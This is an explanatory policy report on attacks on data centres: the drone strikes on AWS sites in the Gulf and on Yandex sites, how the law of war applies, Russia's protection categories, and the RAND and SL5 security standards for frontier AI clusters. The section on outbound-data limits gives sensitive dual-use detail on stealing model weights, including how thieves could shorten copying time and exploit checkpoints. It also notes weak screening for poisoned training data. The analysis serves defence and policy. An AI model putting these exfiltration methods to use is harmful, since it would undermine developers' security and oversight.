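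Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a regional war, and that such a war has an even chance of disabling at least two zones. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk, about 17 times the risk from independent faults. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible figure for war in the Gulf, the risk from war would far exceed the risk from independent faults. Adding another zone nearby would help little, because an attacker could send another drone to hit it.

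Slow repairs made the outage worse. If AWS had restored the first UAE site within seventeen hours, the region might never have had two zones down at once. But bomb damage can take months to repair, which gives an attacker time to strike another site.

S3, the main AWS storage service, is designed to survive the loss of one zone, and the log shows that it ran normally after the first strike. Customers who had spread their applications across zones were also unaffected at that stage. When the second zone failed, many attempts to store or retrieve data in S3 failed too. At one point customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged third zone, because services there depended on the damaged zones.

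| Where a UAE customer's data was | After the first strike | After the second | In September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the first zone hit | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unrecoverable |
| Only in the second zone hit | Available | Unavailable | AWS still working on recovery |
| Spread across all three zones in S3 | Available | Frequent failures | AWS still working on recovery |
| Also copied to Europe | Available | Available from the copy | Available from the copy |

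The remedy was a copy in another region, but data residency rules required many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers to keep data inside the country. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, they could not legally move to a working region abroad and had to endure the outage. Governments often justify such rules on security grounds, and the rules may help against espionage or foreign courts, but here they kept the only copies within range of attack. RUSI points to Estonia's "data embassy", which holds copies of state data abroad, as an example of the opposite approach.

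Availability zones protect a training cluster even less, because it is usually a single site. The owner can keep a copy of the model weights elsewhere, but not several hundred megawatts of spare chips and cooling.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an object qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but states widely accept this definition as customary law. Whether Iran could lawfully use force on Emirati or Bahraini territory at all is a separate question.

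A data centre that an army runs for its own operations passes easily. One that serves only shops, banks and hospitals is civilian, even if its owner is American and even if its loss would hurt the American stock market. (The United States itself takes a broader view than most countries and counts some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort.)

Many cloud sites are neither purely civilian nor purely military. The Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a contract that RUSI values at $9 billion. Kahn reports that the American military runs Anthropic's Claude model on AWS for some intelligence work, and cites news reports that the military used Claude to help identify targets during the strikes on Iran. If a particular building hosted that work, it could become a military objective despite its civilian tenants.

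An attacker would need to know which building to target, and cloud companies do not disclose who their customers are or where they run each customer's work. Under the protocol, an attacker in doubt about an object normally used by civilians must presume that it is civilian. Iran first said that it struck the Bahrain site to find out what the site did. If so, it did not have the knowledge that would have justified the strike.

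Striking a data centre may also bring less military advantage because cloud software can move to other sites. Suppose an air force runs its targeting software in one hall of a data centre, next to halls that process payments and hospital records. Bombing the building gains the attacker very little if the software can move to Europe within minutes, but the advantage could be real if the software has to stay near the fighting because it needs a fast connection.

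The attacker must still consider proportionality. RUSI says this means the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm, but the protocol is more permissive and forbids only attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Deaths caused by a hospital losing its records should count if the attacker could foresee them. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data itself counts as damage, which would matter a great deal to the customers in Bahrain.

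The protocol also requires defending states to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, and an army that rents space beside a bank's servers does the opposite. A separate military cloud would make the bank safer. But it would also cost more, have fewer places to move work in an emergency, and give the enemy a clearly lawful target, so armies have reasons to prefer a shared one.

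### Does designation mark a target?

Calling a data centre critical infrastructure does not change its status in war, which depends on its use. Data centres also lack the special protection that the protocol gives to hospitals, and to dams and nuclear power stations whose destruction could release dangerous forces.

Designation could discourage an attack or encourage one. A government that designates a site because hospitals and banks depend on it warns attackers who care about the law that a strike would severely harm civilians, but also shows attackers who want to cause that harm where to aim. A government that designates a site because it matters to national defence gives attackers some evidence for calling it a military objective. That last risk would be greatest for a training cluster designated on national security grounds.

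The Gulf attacks offer little support for the fear that designation attracts strikes. In its published threats, Iran identified companies by their nationality and their alleged help to enemy forces, and it did not cite inclusion on an official list among its reasons. Publishing the name of a sector, as Britain does, would have given Iran no new information, so the case for secrecy applies mainly to the ranked lists of individual sites.

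Designation does not itself protect a data centre from attack, but it helps if it leads someone to check that a payments system has a copy outside missile range, or that firefighters know how to isolate one hall without cutting power to the whole building.

### What governments and companies changed

American legislators had held a hearing on data centre security by the end of April, but Gulf governments had more urgent decisions to make. The UAE relaxed its data rules to let some organisations move their data abroad while AWS made repairs, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. This was probably the most useful change for customers who still had data to move, although it seems to have been temporary.

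According to the same report, Emirati officials have so far only suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences near them. Burying the server halls would protect the most expensive equipment, but the halls would still need cooling. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by disabling some of its chillers. An underground site with its cooling on the surface would keep its chips and data after a strike, but might still have to shut down.

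AWS urged customers to leave both regions, suspended some billing and rewrote software so that S3 could run on what remained. In an undated statement, Amazon said that many Bahrain customers were already operating from other parts of the world. AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE.

New investment has slowed in places but has not stopped. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But by September OpenAI had not signed a lease for its 1-gigawatt share of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus there. The UAE had spent years seeking access to American chips for the campus. AI capacity costs $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times, so OpenAI's share would put at least $50 billion of equipment and buildings within 200 miles of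 Iran. The war may not be the only reason for the delay, but it gives any tenant a good reason to ask about air defence before signing.

### Who defends a foreign-owned site

The host state is responsible for defending its airspace, whoever owns the buildings below. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground, and a private company cannot normally set up its own missile battery. The United States has bases in the Gulf and could help, but American ownership of a data centre does not by itself oblige American forces to defend it.

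Kahn reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that companies expanding in the Middle East might need "missile defense on data centers". Somebody would have to supply the interceptors and decide when to fire them. RUSI argues that Iran's attacks were partly meant to use up air defence stocks, so every battery that guards a data centre leaves less for an airport or a desalination plant. A government can choose sensibly which sites to defend only if it knows what each one does, and RUSI says most states do not know which critical services depend on which cloud buildings.

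Operators can still limit the damage by keeping spare parts and separating equipment, as they would against saboteurs, and by making it easy to copy data abroad. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the companies should owe in return. In one reasonable bargain, the host government would tell an operator before construction how much air defence to expect, and the operator would tell the government what it knows about the essential services that run in the data centre.

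## Russia and Ukraine, autumn 2026: data centres as targets and Russia's three protection categories

Less than seven months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine began striking each other's data centres. Within weeks, by the end of November 2026, Russia's government had issued recommendations that sort critical data centres into three categories, ordered private operators to set aside a tenth of their capacity, and threatened to take over the property of any that refused.

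### The strikes

From 23 September, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Free Press Journal, citing Reuters, reports that some sites suspended operations and that one attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet. Russia's defence ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

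Drones then hit three of Yandex's five large data centres in four days. Yandex is Russia's biggest technology company and runs a search engine, a cloud business and the AI model YandexGPT. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes, but said Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its own data centres.

| Date (October) | Site | What Yandex confirmed | AI supercomputers there |
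|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Complete shutdown | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| 9 | Kaluga region | Drones completely disabled several modules | None of the three |
| 11 | Vladimir region | Complete shutdown after a drone attack | Galushkin |

T-Invariant, an independent Russian-language science publication, reported that the attacks may have knocked out all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Yandex has disclosed nothing about the machines' condition, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, which relays the report. All three were in buildings that shut down completely, so they almost certainly stopped running for a time, but the shutdowns don't show whether the machines survived.

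It is also unclear what the drones were aimed at in Sasovo. The data centre there occupies part of the site of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies the Russian defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* left open whether the target was the factory, the data centre or both. The distinction matters legally because a defence supplier is a much clearer military objective than a cloud site with civilian customers. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir, together with Zelensky's remark, make it more likely, though not certain, that Ukraine meant to hit the data centre.

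More attacks followed. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, confirmed an attack on its data centre in Balakovo on 14 October and said its systems were working normally. Drones attacked a site owned by the internet company VK on 18 October and later attacked Federal Tax Service facilities.

Three Yandex data centres were damaged even though each is more than 200 kilometres from the other two, at least twice the maximum spacing of Amazon's zones in the Gulf. An insider told the news outlet The Bell that Yandex could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. After the Sasovo site was damaged, users had already reported trouble with the Russian Railways website, several banks' and retailers' systems, and state news agencies. Meduza suggests that some of these failures came from trying to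 move work onto the remaining servers.

Yandex stored copies of cloud storage files at several sites, but customers who rented virtual machines were responsible for their own backups. After the attacks, Yandex added drone strikes to the events for which its user agreement excludes liability. The company said the change only clarified existing law.

### Why AI hardware is hard to restore

A fire can ruin servers that a drone did not hit. Many data centres save electricity by cooling their servers with outside air, which fans pull in through filters. If something burns nearby, the fans also pull in smoke, and ordinary filters let the finest soot through. Soot can conduct electricity, and smoke from burning plastic leaves acidic residues that corrode metal contacts, so a server may work when engineers first switch it back on and fail weeks later.

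Operators can close the air intakes, but the halls then overheat within minutes unless they also shut down the machines. Liquid cooling only reduces the problem, because network switches and power supplies often still rely on fans. This is a general hazard of outside-air cooling, but soot damage to the Yandex supercomputers remains unconfirmed.

Replacing the chips would be harder than cleaning them. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov use Nvidia A100 chips, which Yandex bought before Western sanctions cut off its supply. A specialist interviewed by T-Invariant said money was only part of the problem, because chips and other components are scarce worldwide. If the machines are lost, Tom's Hardware expects Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure.

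These were not frontier machines by 2026 standards. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to about 101st. A large American developer could easily replace that much computing power, but a Russian one may not be able to. Sberbank says Russian AI developers are six to nine months behind their American and Chinese rivals, mainly because of the shortage of imported chips. T-Invariant judged that only two of Russia's six largest supercomputers, both Sberbank's, were relatively well protected from drones.

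### The August power to take over infrastructure

Russia already had a severe penalty for poor protection when the strikes on its data centres began. President Putin signed Decree 604 on 24 August, after a summer of attacks on oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses. The government can now, on the president's instruction, put a company's property under temporary state management. The Insider, an independent Russian news site, lists the grounds:

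- The owner fails to take security measures, or takes them too late.
- The owner breaks existing security requirements or endangers the site's normal operation.
- Its measures against drones are ineffective.
- It is too slow to repair the site after an attack.

By default, the federal property agency manages the assets, with all the owner's powers except the right to dispose of them. State management can extend to the company's shares, and the decree sets no time limit. The decree lists communications facilities, power plants and factories among the assets covered, and leaves the list open. It does not name data centres, but the digital ministry has since treated them as covered.

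First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the government did not intend to use the power on a large scale. Companies still have reason to worry. The lawyer Anton Samokhvalov told the business newspaper Kommersant that a drone strike does not prove that the owner broke any rules. He added that the decree leaves unclear whether a failure at one site would justify taking over the company's other sites.

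It is also unclear where the owner's responsibility ends and the defence ministry's begins. A data centre company can put up nets, but it cannot run a regional air defence system, so it could lose control of its property because the army missed a drone. The repair condition is especially harsh for AI sites, because a company that cannot legally buy replacement chips will be slow to restore a training cluster however hard it tries.

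### The three categories

The digital ministry announced an industry task force on 21 October. Four days later, Kommersant reported that the ministry had approved its recommendations, only 17 days after the Sasovo strike. They divide critical data centres into three categories:

- K1 covers strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more.
- K2 covers sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry, where the disruption could last four hours or more.
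- K3 covers corporate data centres whose loss would seriously harm particular organisations without large-scale consequences for the state.

The recommendations apply to existing, planned and unfinished data centres, whoever owns them. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, gives the fullest account of the measures. Existing sites should be made harder to see from the air and fitted with barriers, anti-drone nets, sensors and electronic jamming. Reinforced structures should protect the server halls, cooling and power supply from blast and fragments.

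A net may set off a drone's warhead before it reaches the wall, but the explosion can still wreck a chiller a few metres away. Jamming is less effective against drones that can navigate without satellites or a radio link. Operators therefore need the reinforced structures even if they have the other defences.

New K1 facilities should preferably be underground, in rock or in bunkers. New K2 facilities can use solid buildings above ground, and new K3 facilities can use ordinary ones. Developers should also consider a site's distance from the national border, airfields, energy facilities, transport hubs and major roads. Press summaries of this list do not mention arms factories, although the Sasovo case suggests they should be on it.

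The recommendations also include running critical services from several distant sites and setting up a coordination centre to link operators with the armed forces, the national guard and the emergency services. That could address one of the problems in the Gulf, where firefighters had to cut the power to a whole building.

Industry participants estimate that the measures will raise data centre prices by up to about 10 per cent before inflation. Another estimate puts the cost of shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections at 5 to 10 per cent of a site's value. Roman Chustuzian, an investor quoted by the news agency SIA, called that cost trivial compared with months of downtime and the loss of 87 per cent of the site's value.

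His argument depends on the risk of attack. If protection costs 5 per cent of a site's value and can prevent an 87 per cent loss, it pays for itself once it reduces the chance of that loss by about 6 percentage points over the site's life. If it costs 10 per cent, the reduction needed is about 11 points. These figures leave out downtime, and including its cost would strengthen his case. In late 2026, an operator near Moscow could reasonably expect a reduction that large if the defences work, but an operator in eastern Siberia probably could not.

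### What is binding

SecurityLab reports that the ministry has not said publicly which recommendations will become compulsory, or when. An operator would still be unwise to ignore them, because Decree 604 makes inadequate protection a reason for a takeover, and the government could cite the recommendations as evidence of what adequate protection means.

The clearest new duty comes from Decree 802, which Putin signed on 2 November. It gave private data centre owners ten days to reserve 10 per cent of their space and capacity, according to Kommersant's *Путин обязал частные ЦОД зарезервировать 10% мощностей для нужд государства* (2026). If a government subcommittee asks for the reserve, the operator must provide it within a day. The reserve is meant for online services on a "white list", which the state keeps available when it shuts down mobile internet for security reasons. These include government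 portals, banks, transport services and online cinemas.

At a meeting on 6 November, the ministry warned operators that missing the 12 November deadline could lead to measures under Decree 604. Operators without spare capacity would have to disconnect paying customers. One of them, Datahouse, wrote to its customers asking which racks they could give up, and said it would choose for them if they did not answer.

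The rule took effect before the government had settled how it would work. CNews, a technology news site, reported that data centres used only for their owner's needs were exempt and that operators could calculate the 10 per cent across all their sites. But according to ServerNews, the authorities say corporate data centres are covered too, and Datahouse is calculating its reserve site by site. In late November, the rules for the subcommittee that would call on the reserve were still awaiting final approval.

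The size of the reserve also looks arbitrary. Russia had about 85,800 commercial rack spaces at the end of 2025, so a tenth would be about 8,580. CNews reports that the main government services portal might need about 900. Other services on the list would need space too, but the government does not appear to have published a calculation to support the 10 per cent figure.

The location of reserve capacity may matter more than its quantity. About 80 per cent of Russia's rack spaces are in Moscow and the surrounding region, where data centres are almost full. ServerNews reports that operators may create their reserve at unpopular sites, most often in the regions. This might put the spare capacity further from drone attacks, depending on the region.

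Russia has reviewed its policy very quickly, but the duties are still unclear. The government had a category system within three weeks of the first Yandex strike and a binding order eight days after that, while Britain was still legislating for data centre duties more than two years after designation. Yet in late November a Russian operator could have been under threat of a takeover without knowing whether its building was covered.

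### Underground or abroad

Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters in October that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. Few details are public. Ukraine had changed its rules around the time of the 2022 invasion so that it could keep government data abroad. Foreign copies protect the data but not the servers in Ukraine, and the country still needs local equipment to connect households and run services if its international links fail.

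Decree 802 lets Russian services use foreign data centres temporarily, with approval from a subcommittee and the Federal Security Service. At least three of the ten largest operators are talking to providers in Central Asia about storing backups and renting AI chips there, according to the technology site iXBT. A lawyer warned that the decree does not expressly lift the ban on keeping Russians' personal data abroad, so a company that moved its backups abroad to protect them from strikes could be fined. The UAE had to relax similar rules after the March strikes.

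Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said on 12 November that he would rather data centres "went underground" than moved abroad. Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, plans to build underground sites, but treats this as the last of three protections, after a backup site with copies of the data and a network of distant sites that share the work. That order makes sense because copies and distance also help against fires and power cuts, while building underground mainly helps against bombs.

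Burying a large AI cluster would be especially difficult. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a 300-megawatt site must continuously remove about 300 megawatts of heat. This requires cooling equipment at the surface. Generators also need air intakes and exhaust outlets, and power and fibre cables need entry points. Engineers would have to duplicate and armour all of these. At 30 kilowatts a rack, the cluster would fill 10,000 racks. If each rack needed three square metres including the aisles, the halls alone would cover 30,000 square metres, or about four football pitches.

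As a cheaper alternative, the governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, has proposed putting data centres in disused quarries about 300 metres deep, where groundwater could help with cooling. A drone could still dive into an open quarry, so the region's distance from Ukraine, about 3,000 kilometres, would probably protect a data centre better than the quarry itself.

On 24 November, Putin ordered the government to approve a programme of data centres in coal regions by the end of 2026. The programme's appeal lies partly in supporting the coal industry, not only in security. It could suit AI training, which does not need to be close to users. For operators that stay where they are, a rule that took effect on 22 November allows counter-drone installations on public land without a formal land allocation, according to the business site Klerk.ru.

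### A training cluster under the Russian categories

The Russian categories are based on how soon and how widely an outage causes harm. A cluster used only for training does badly on that test. Its loss would stop no government function for an hour and no regional system for four, so it would probably belong in K3. These invented examples apply the published definitions:

| Site | Effect of losing it | Likely category | Building for a new site |
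|---|---|---|---|
| National tax system with no quick backup | Tax collection stops for a day | K1 | Underground or bunker |
| The same system with a backup that starts in ten minutes | Tax collection stops for ten minutes | Not K1 on the one-hour test | Depends on its other users |
| Training cluster that also hosts regional hospital records | Hospitals lose their records for six hours | K2 | Solid building above ground |
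| Training cluster only | The developer's next model is a year late | K3 | Ordinary building |

Sasovo might have reached K2 because of the cloud customers who shared the site with the supercomputers. If Yandex had put the same machines in a separate building, they could have received less protection despite being just as hard to replace.

The definition of K3 assumes that the harm stays with particular organisations, which may be wrong for the few clusters that a country cannot replace. In Russia, the loss of a few machines could set back the whole country's AI development, and the armed forces may want the models trained on such machines. Officials might still defend K3 on the grounds that bunkers are expensive and that a government at war should protect hospital records and tax systems before a company's chatbot. That argument is good when the developer can buy new chips, but it is much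 weaker in Russia.

The tax example also shows that a site's category depends on whether its backup still works. Before 8 October, Vladimir was one of five large Yandex sites. Three days later, with Sasovo shut down and Kaluga damaged, its loss mattered far more, although the building itself had not changed. A periodic review would miss such a change, so officials would need to reassess the surviving sites after every successful strike. They could also consider how long each site's equipment would take to replace, which would move an irreplaceable training cluster up the list even if its loss had no noticeable effect in the first hour.

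## Security standards for frontier training clusters

Russia's categories would probably allow a cluster used only for training to be housed in an ordinary building, because few people would notice if the cluster stopped running. American security researchers instead consider who would want to steal what the cluster contains, and they think the most capable models may need rooms like those where intelligence agencies keep their secrets.

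### RAND's five security levels

By 2023, AI companies had begun promising to match their security to the dangers of each model, but had not specified what that security would involve. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, offered a common scale that defines each security level by the attacker a system should be likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Example of a measure added |
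|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Several people must approve sensitive access to the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave weight storage |
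| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections (from the later SL5 Standard) |

The same intelligence agency could be an attacker at either RAND's SL4 or SL5, depending on the operation. SL4 concerns operations that a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 concerns operations against the few targets to which it gives its best people and tools.

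RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, mostly from government security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessed passwords to armed break-ins and military takeover. One method uses a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

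The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the estimates behind SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for a frontier cluster, are the least certain. RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

The scale also covers only theft of weights, so it excludes attacks that burn down a cluster or spoil a training run without copying anything. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the method to the techniques used to build a model. These are harder to guard than weights because an engineer can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

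### Who wrote the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most detailed public attempt to turn the top level into requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and appeared as a research paper in May. The task force's technical group has about 100 members from AI developers, government and colocation companies. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, who do not necessarily endorse all of the draft.

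The SL5 Standard is not law and no regulator enforces it, although governments have taken an interest in the subject, as the British call for views on secure AI infrastructure showed. A separate RAND report on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries identifies four things that make companies comply with security rules: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The standard supplies requirements, and a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify each site. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

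The standards describe the attacker in some detail, much as a regulator does for a nuclear plant. This attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state's existing spy networks and infrastructure.

The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as new buildings and new chips. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so it sets out what SL5 adds to the catalogue. The additions fall into ten of the catalogue's control families.

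### The building

The construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs the rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive classified material. Any computer that can reach the protected models over a network must be in such a room, which the standard calls a Red Zone.

A Red Zone has a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing and no windows unless safety codes require them. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible outside approved containers, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. The weights in a running cluster are in constant use, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply, and a site that relied on police 20 minutes away would not meet it.

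Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals, and a well-equipped eavesdropper may be able to recover information from them. Measures to prevent this are known as TEMPEST. A Red Zone needs radio shielding and filtered power, and the racks that process protected models need their own shielding. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which reduces signal power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks need the full specification.

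ICD 705 was written for secure rooms, which are much smaller than training halls. The 300-megawatt cluster considered earlier would need about 30,000 square metres of halls, all inside the barrier. Every coolant pipe, power cable and air duct makes a hole in that barrier, and engineers would have to seal or shield each one without trapping heat in the building. This would be difficult to design into a new data centre and harder to add to a fully occupied one, where the work could mean emptying the halls.

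### Access control and personnel

People enter and leave a Red Zone through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops a second person from following the first. Phones, other wireless devices and video conferencing systems are forbidden.

Only staff with SenL-5, the highest of five sensitivity levels, may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including plumbers repairing coolant leaks, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian, must also approve important operations on the weights.

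The standard assigns every job a sensitivity level (SenL). All employees fill in a private version of the disclosure form that American officials complete for a security clearance, and those in the top two levels and their referees are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. SenL-4 adds notice of travel plans, and SenL-5 adds restrictions after leaving the company.

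These checks still fall short of a government clearance. A company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain, and it cannot ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, may limit how far employers can monitor staff. The draft leaves open how companies should vet foreign citizens and whether private vetting can ever be good enough.

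### The hardware supply chain

For ordinary equipment, the standard mostly follows existing American guidance. Buyers should use several suppliers where they can, pass their security requirements on to subcontractors, and inspect parts for tampering and counterfeiting. Inspection on arrival also checks the chain of custody.

The requirements for AI chips are newer. In most servers, a host computer controls the AI chips, so someone who takes over the host may be able to read the chips' memory. An SL5 chip would block this access. It would decrypt data only inside itself, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only approved code and prove its identity before receiving anything secret. It would also resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing its data. The buyer would test a sample of chips from each delivery before accepting it.

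Thiergart and colleagues could not identify a commercial chip that fully meets these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on security features in the host's processor. The protections on commercial AI chips are also not meant to stop physical attacks. Developers would have to ask for changes while a chip was still being designed. Even a very large customer may struggle to persuade one of the few suppliers to redesign its main product, especially when it is scarce.

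### Network isolation

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It contains smaller, more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models. Work that needs the weights, such as training or running a model, takes place in an enclave. Most experiments run elsewhere on the network, where researchers have more freedom.

Each enclave must fit within a single facility. The wider network can span several sites, but all traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the data is encrypted.

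Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and engineers can't write and run code there interactively. Outside data must first go through a separate staging area, where software scans it for poisoned training examples and hidden instructions to the model. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. This screening is one of the weakest parts of the scheme, because nobody yet knows how to detect such material reliably when a sophisticated attacker has disguised it.

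### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

A Weight Enclave also has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because a model is normally far larger than the answers it needs to send out.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The whole model is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries a billion bits each second, so a thief who could use all of it would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Slower limits lengthen the theft in proportion:

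| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At the fastest of these speeds, a thief could copy all the weights in one evening. At the slowest, a security team that noticed the theft after a week would have lost less than 8 per cent of the weights, which would probably be of little use without the rest. Under the slowest limit, a thief who used only 1 per cent of the permitted traffic to avoid attention would need about 25 years.

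A megabit per second can still carry about 20,000 words of English each second, at six bytes a word, which should be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. A service sending ten words a second to each of a million customers would need 480 megabits per second, and a thief who took over that whole connection could copy the model in less than five hours. The limit therefore protects models used inside a company much better than models sold to the public.

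The thief can also halve the copying time by rounding each weight to half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse. If the company keeps the model in five enclaves, a thief with access to all of them could copy a fifth from each and finish in 19 days instead of 93. Officials or auditors checking a limit on outbound data should therefore calculate the copying time from the smallest useful copy of the model and the combined rate of all exits.

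A limit on how fast data can leave the cluster does not prevent every theft. Someone could carry out a terabyte drive in a pocket, which is one reason for the strict rules on entry. A rival could also collect a model's ordinary answers and use them to train an imitation. Small files remain exposed even under the limit, since a one-megabyte document describing a new training method would leave in eight seconds.

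The bandwidth limit also hinders legitimate use. Two sites that train one model together must keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, exchanging a terabyte would take 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers might carry encrypted drives between the sites each day, but they call the idea speculative. If it doesn't work, a developer that adopts SL5 may have to train each model at a single site.

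### What ordinary data centre standards leave out

Most data centre companies already follow several security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 paper from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), an American think tank, examines whether AI needs another. It applies widely used standards to one test case, a data centre with a single owner and no tenants, dedicated to training frontier models. It looks for places where a standard assumes a network layout or a traffic inspection point that such a site does not have.

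FAI reports the gaps it found for the standards as a group, so the last column below is an inference from what each standard was written to do.

| Standard | Main purpose | Likely weakness at a training site |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Managing cyber risk in any organisation | Describes goals but not how to reach them with AI hardware |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Protecting US government systems | Very detailed, but needs adapting to AI chips and model files |
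| NIST SP 800-171 | Protecting sensitive unclassified information held by contractors | Concentrates on secrecy, so does less against sabotage |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing harm from AI systems | Gives little detail on guarding buildings or hardware |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Running a company's security programme | The company chooses controls from its own view of the risks |
| SOC 2 | Assuring a service company's customers | A site with no customers may have nobody asking for the report |
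| Cloud Security Alliance matrices | Securing cloud services | Divide duties between provider and customer, who are the same here |

The largest technical gap is in inspecting traffic inside the data centre. Traditional defences inspect traffic entering and leaving it, but most data in a training cluster moves between chips, far too quickly for ordinary equipment to inspect. An intruder who is already inside may therefore avoid inspection entirely.

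Another gap concerns the separate management network that engineers use to restart servers and update their built-in software. Anyone who controls this network can affect the whole cluster at once. FAI recommends treating it as one of the most sensitive parts of the site. FAI also finds too little protection against tampering with hardware and built-in software, and against eavesdropping on electronic emissions.

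Training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let engineers resume after a fault. They look like routine backups to an operator, but a thief could take the model elsewhere by stealing any one of them. Existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoints and lack a shared vocabulary for incidents such as a poisoned training run. Engineers who suspect such an incident will also be reluctant to stop thousands of expensive chips while they investigate.

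FAI recommends building on the older standards by starting with the strictest version of SP 800-53 and adding rules for AI, as the SL5 Standard did. Neither document fully covers how to protect a cluster used both to train new models and to sell access to old ones, because FAI's test case has no customers and the SL5 network has no public services.

### Attacks meant to stop the training

A rival state may want to stop another country from training a powerful model even if it cannot obtain the model. Thiergart and colleagues include this motive in their description of the attacker. They expect AI systems to take over much of AI research. A developer with a small lead could then extend it quickly, and a rival that fell behind might have little time to respond.

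A state that attacks a training cluster may only want to delay the developer. The strikes on Amazon and Yandex put data centres out of action for weeks or months, and a drone that destroyed the cooling at a training site could do the same, even if the developer still had the weights. Limits on outgoing data and rooms built to protect secrets would hardly hinder such an attack, because the attacker does not need to copy the model or stay hidden.

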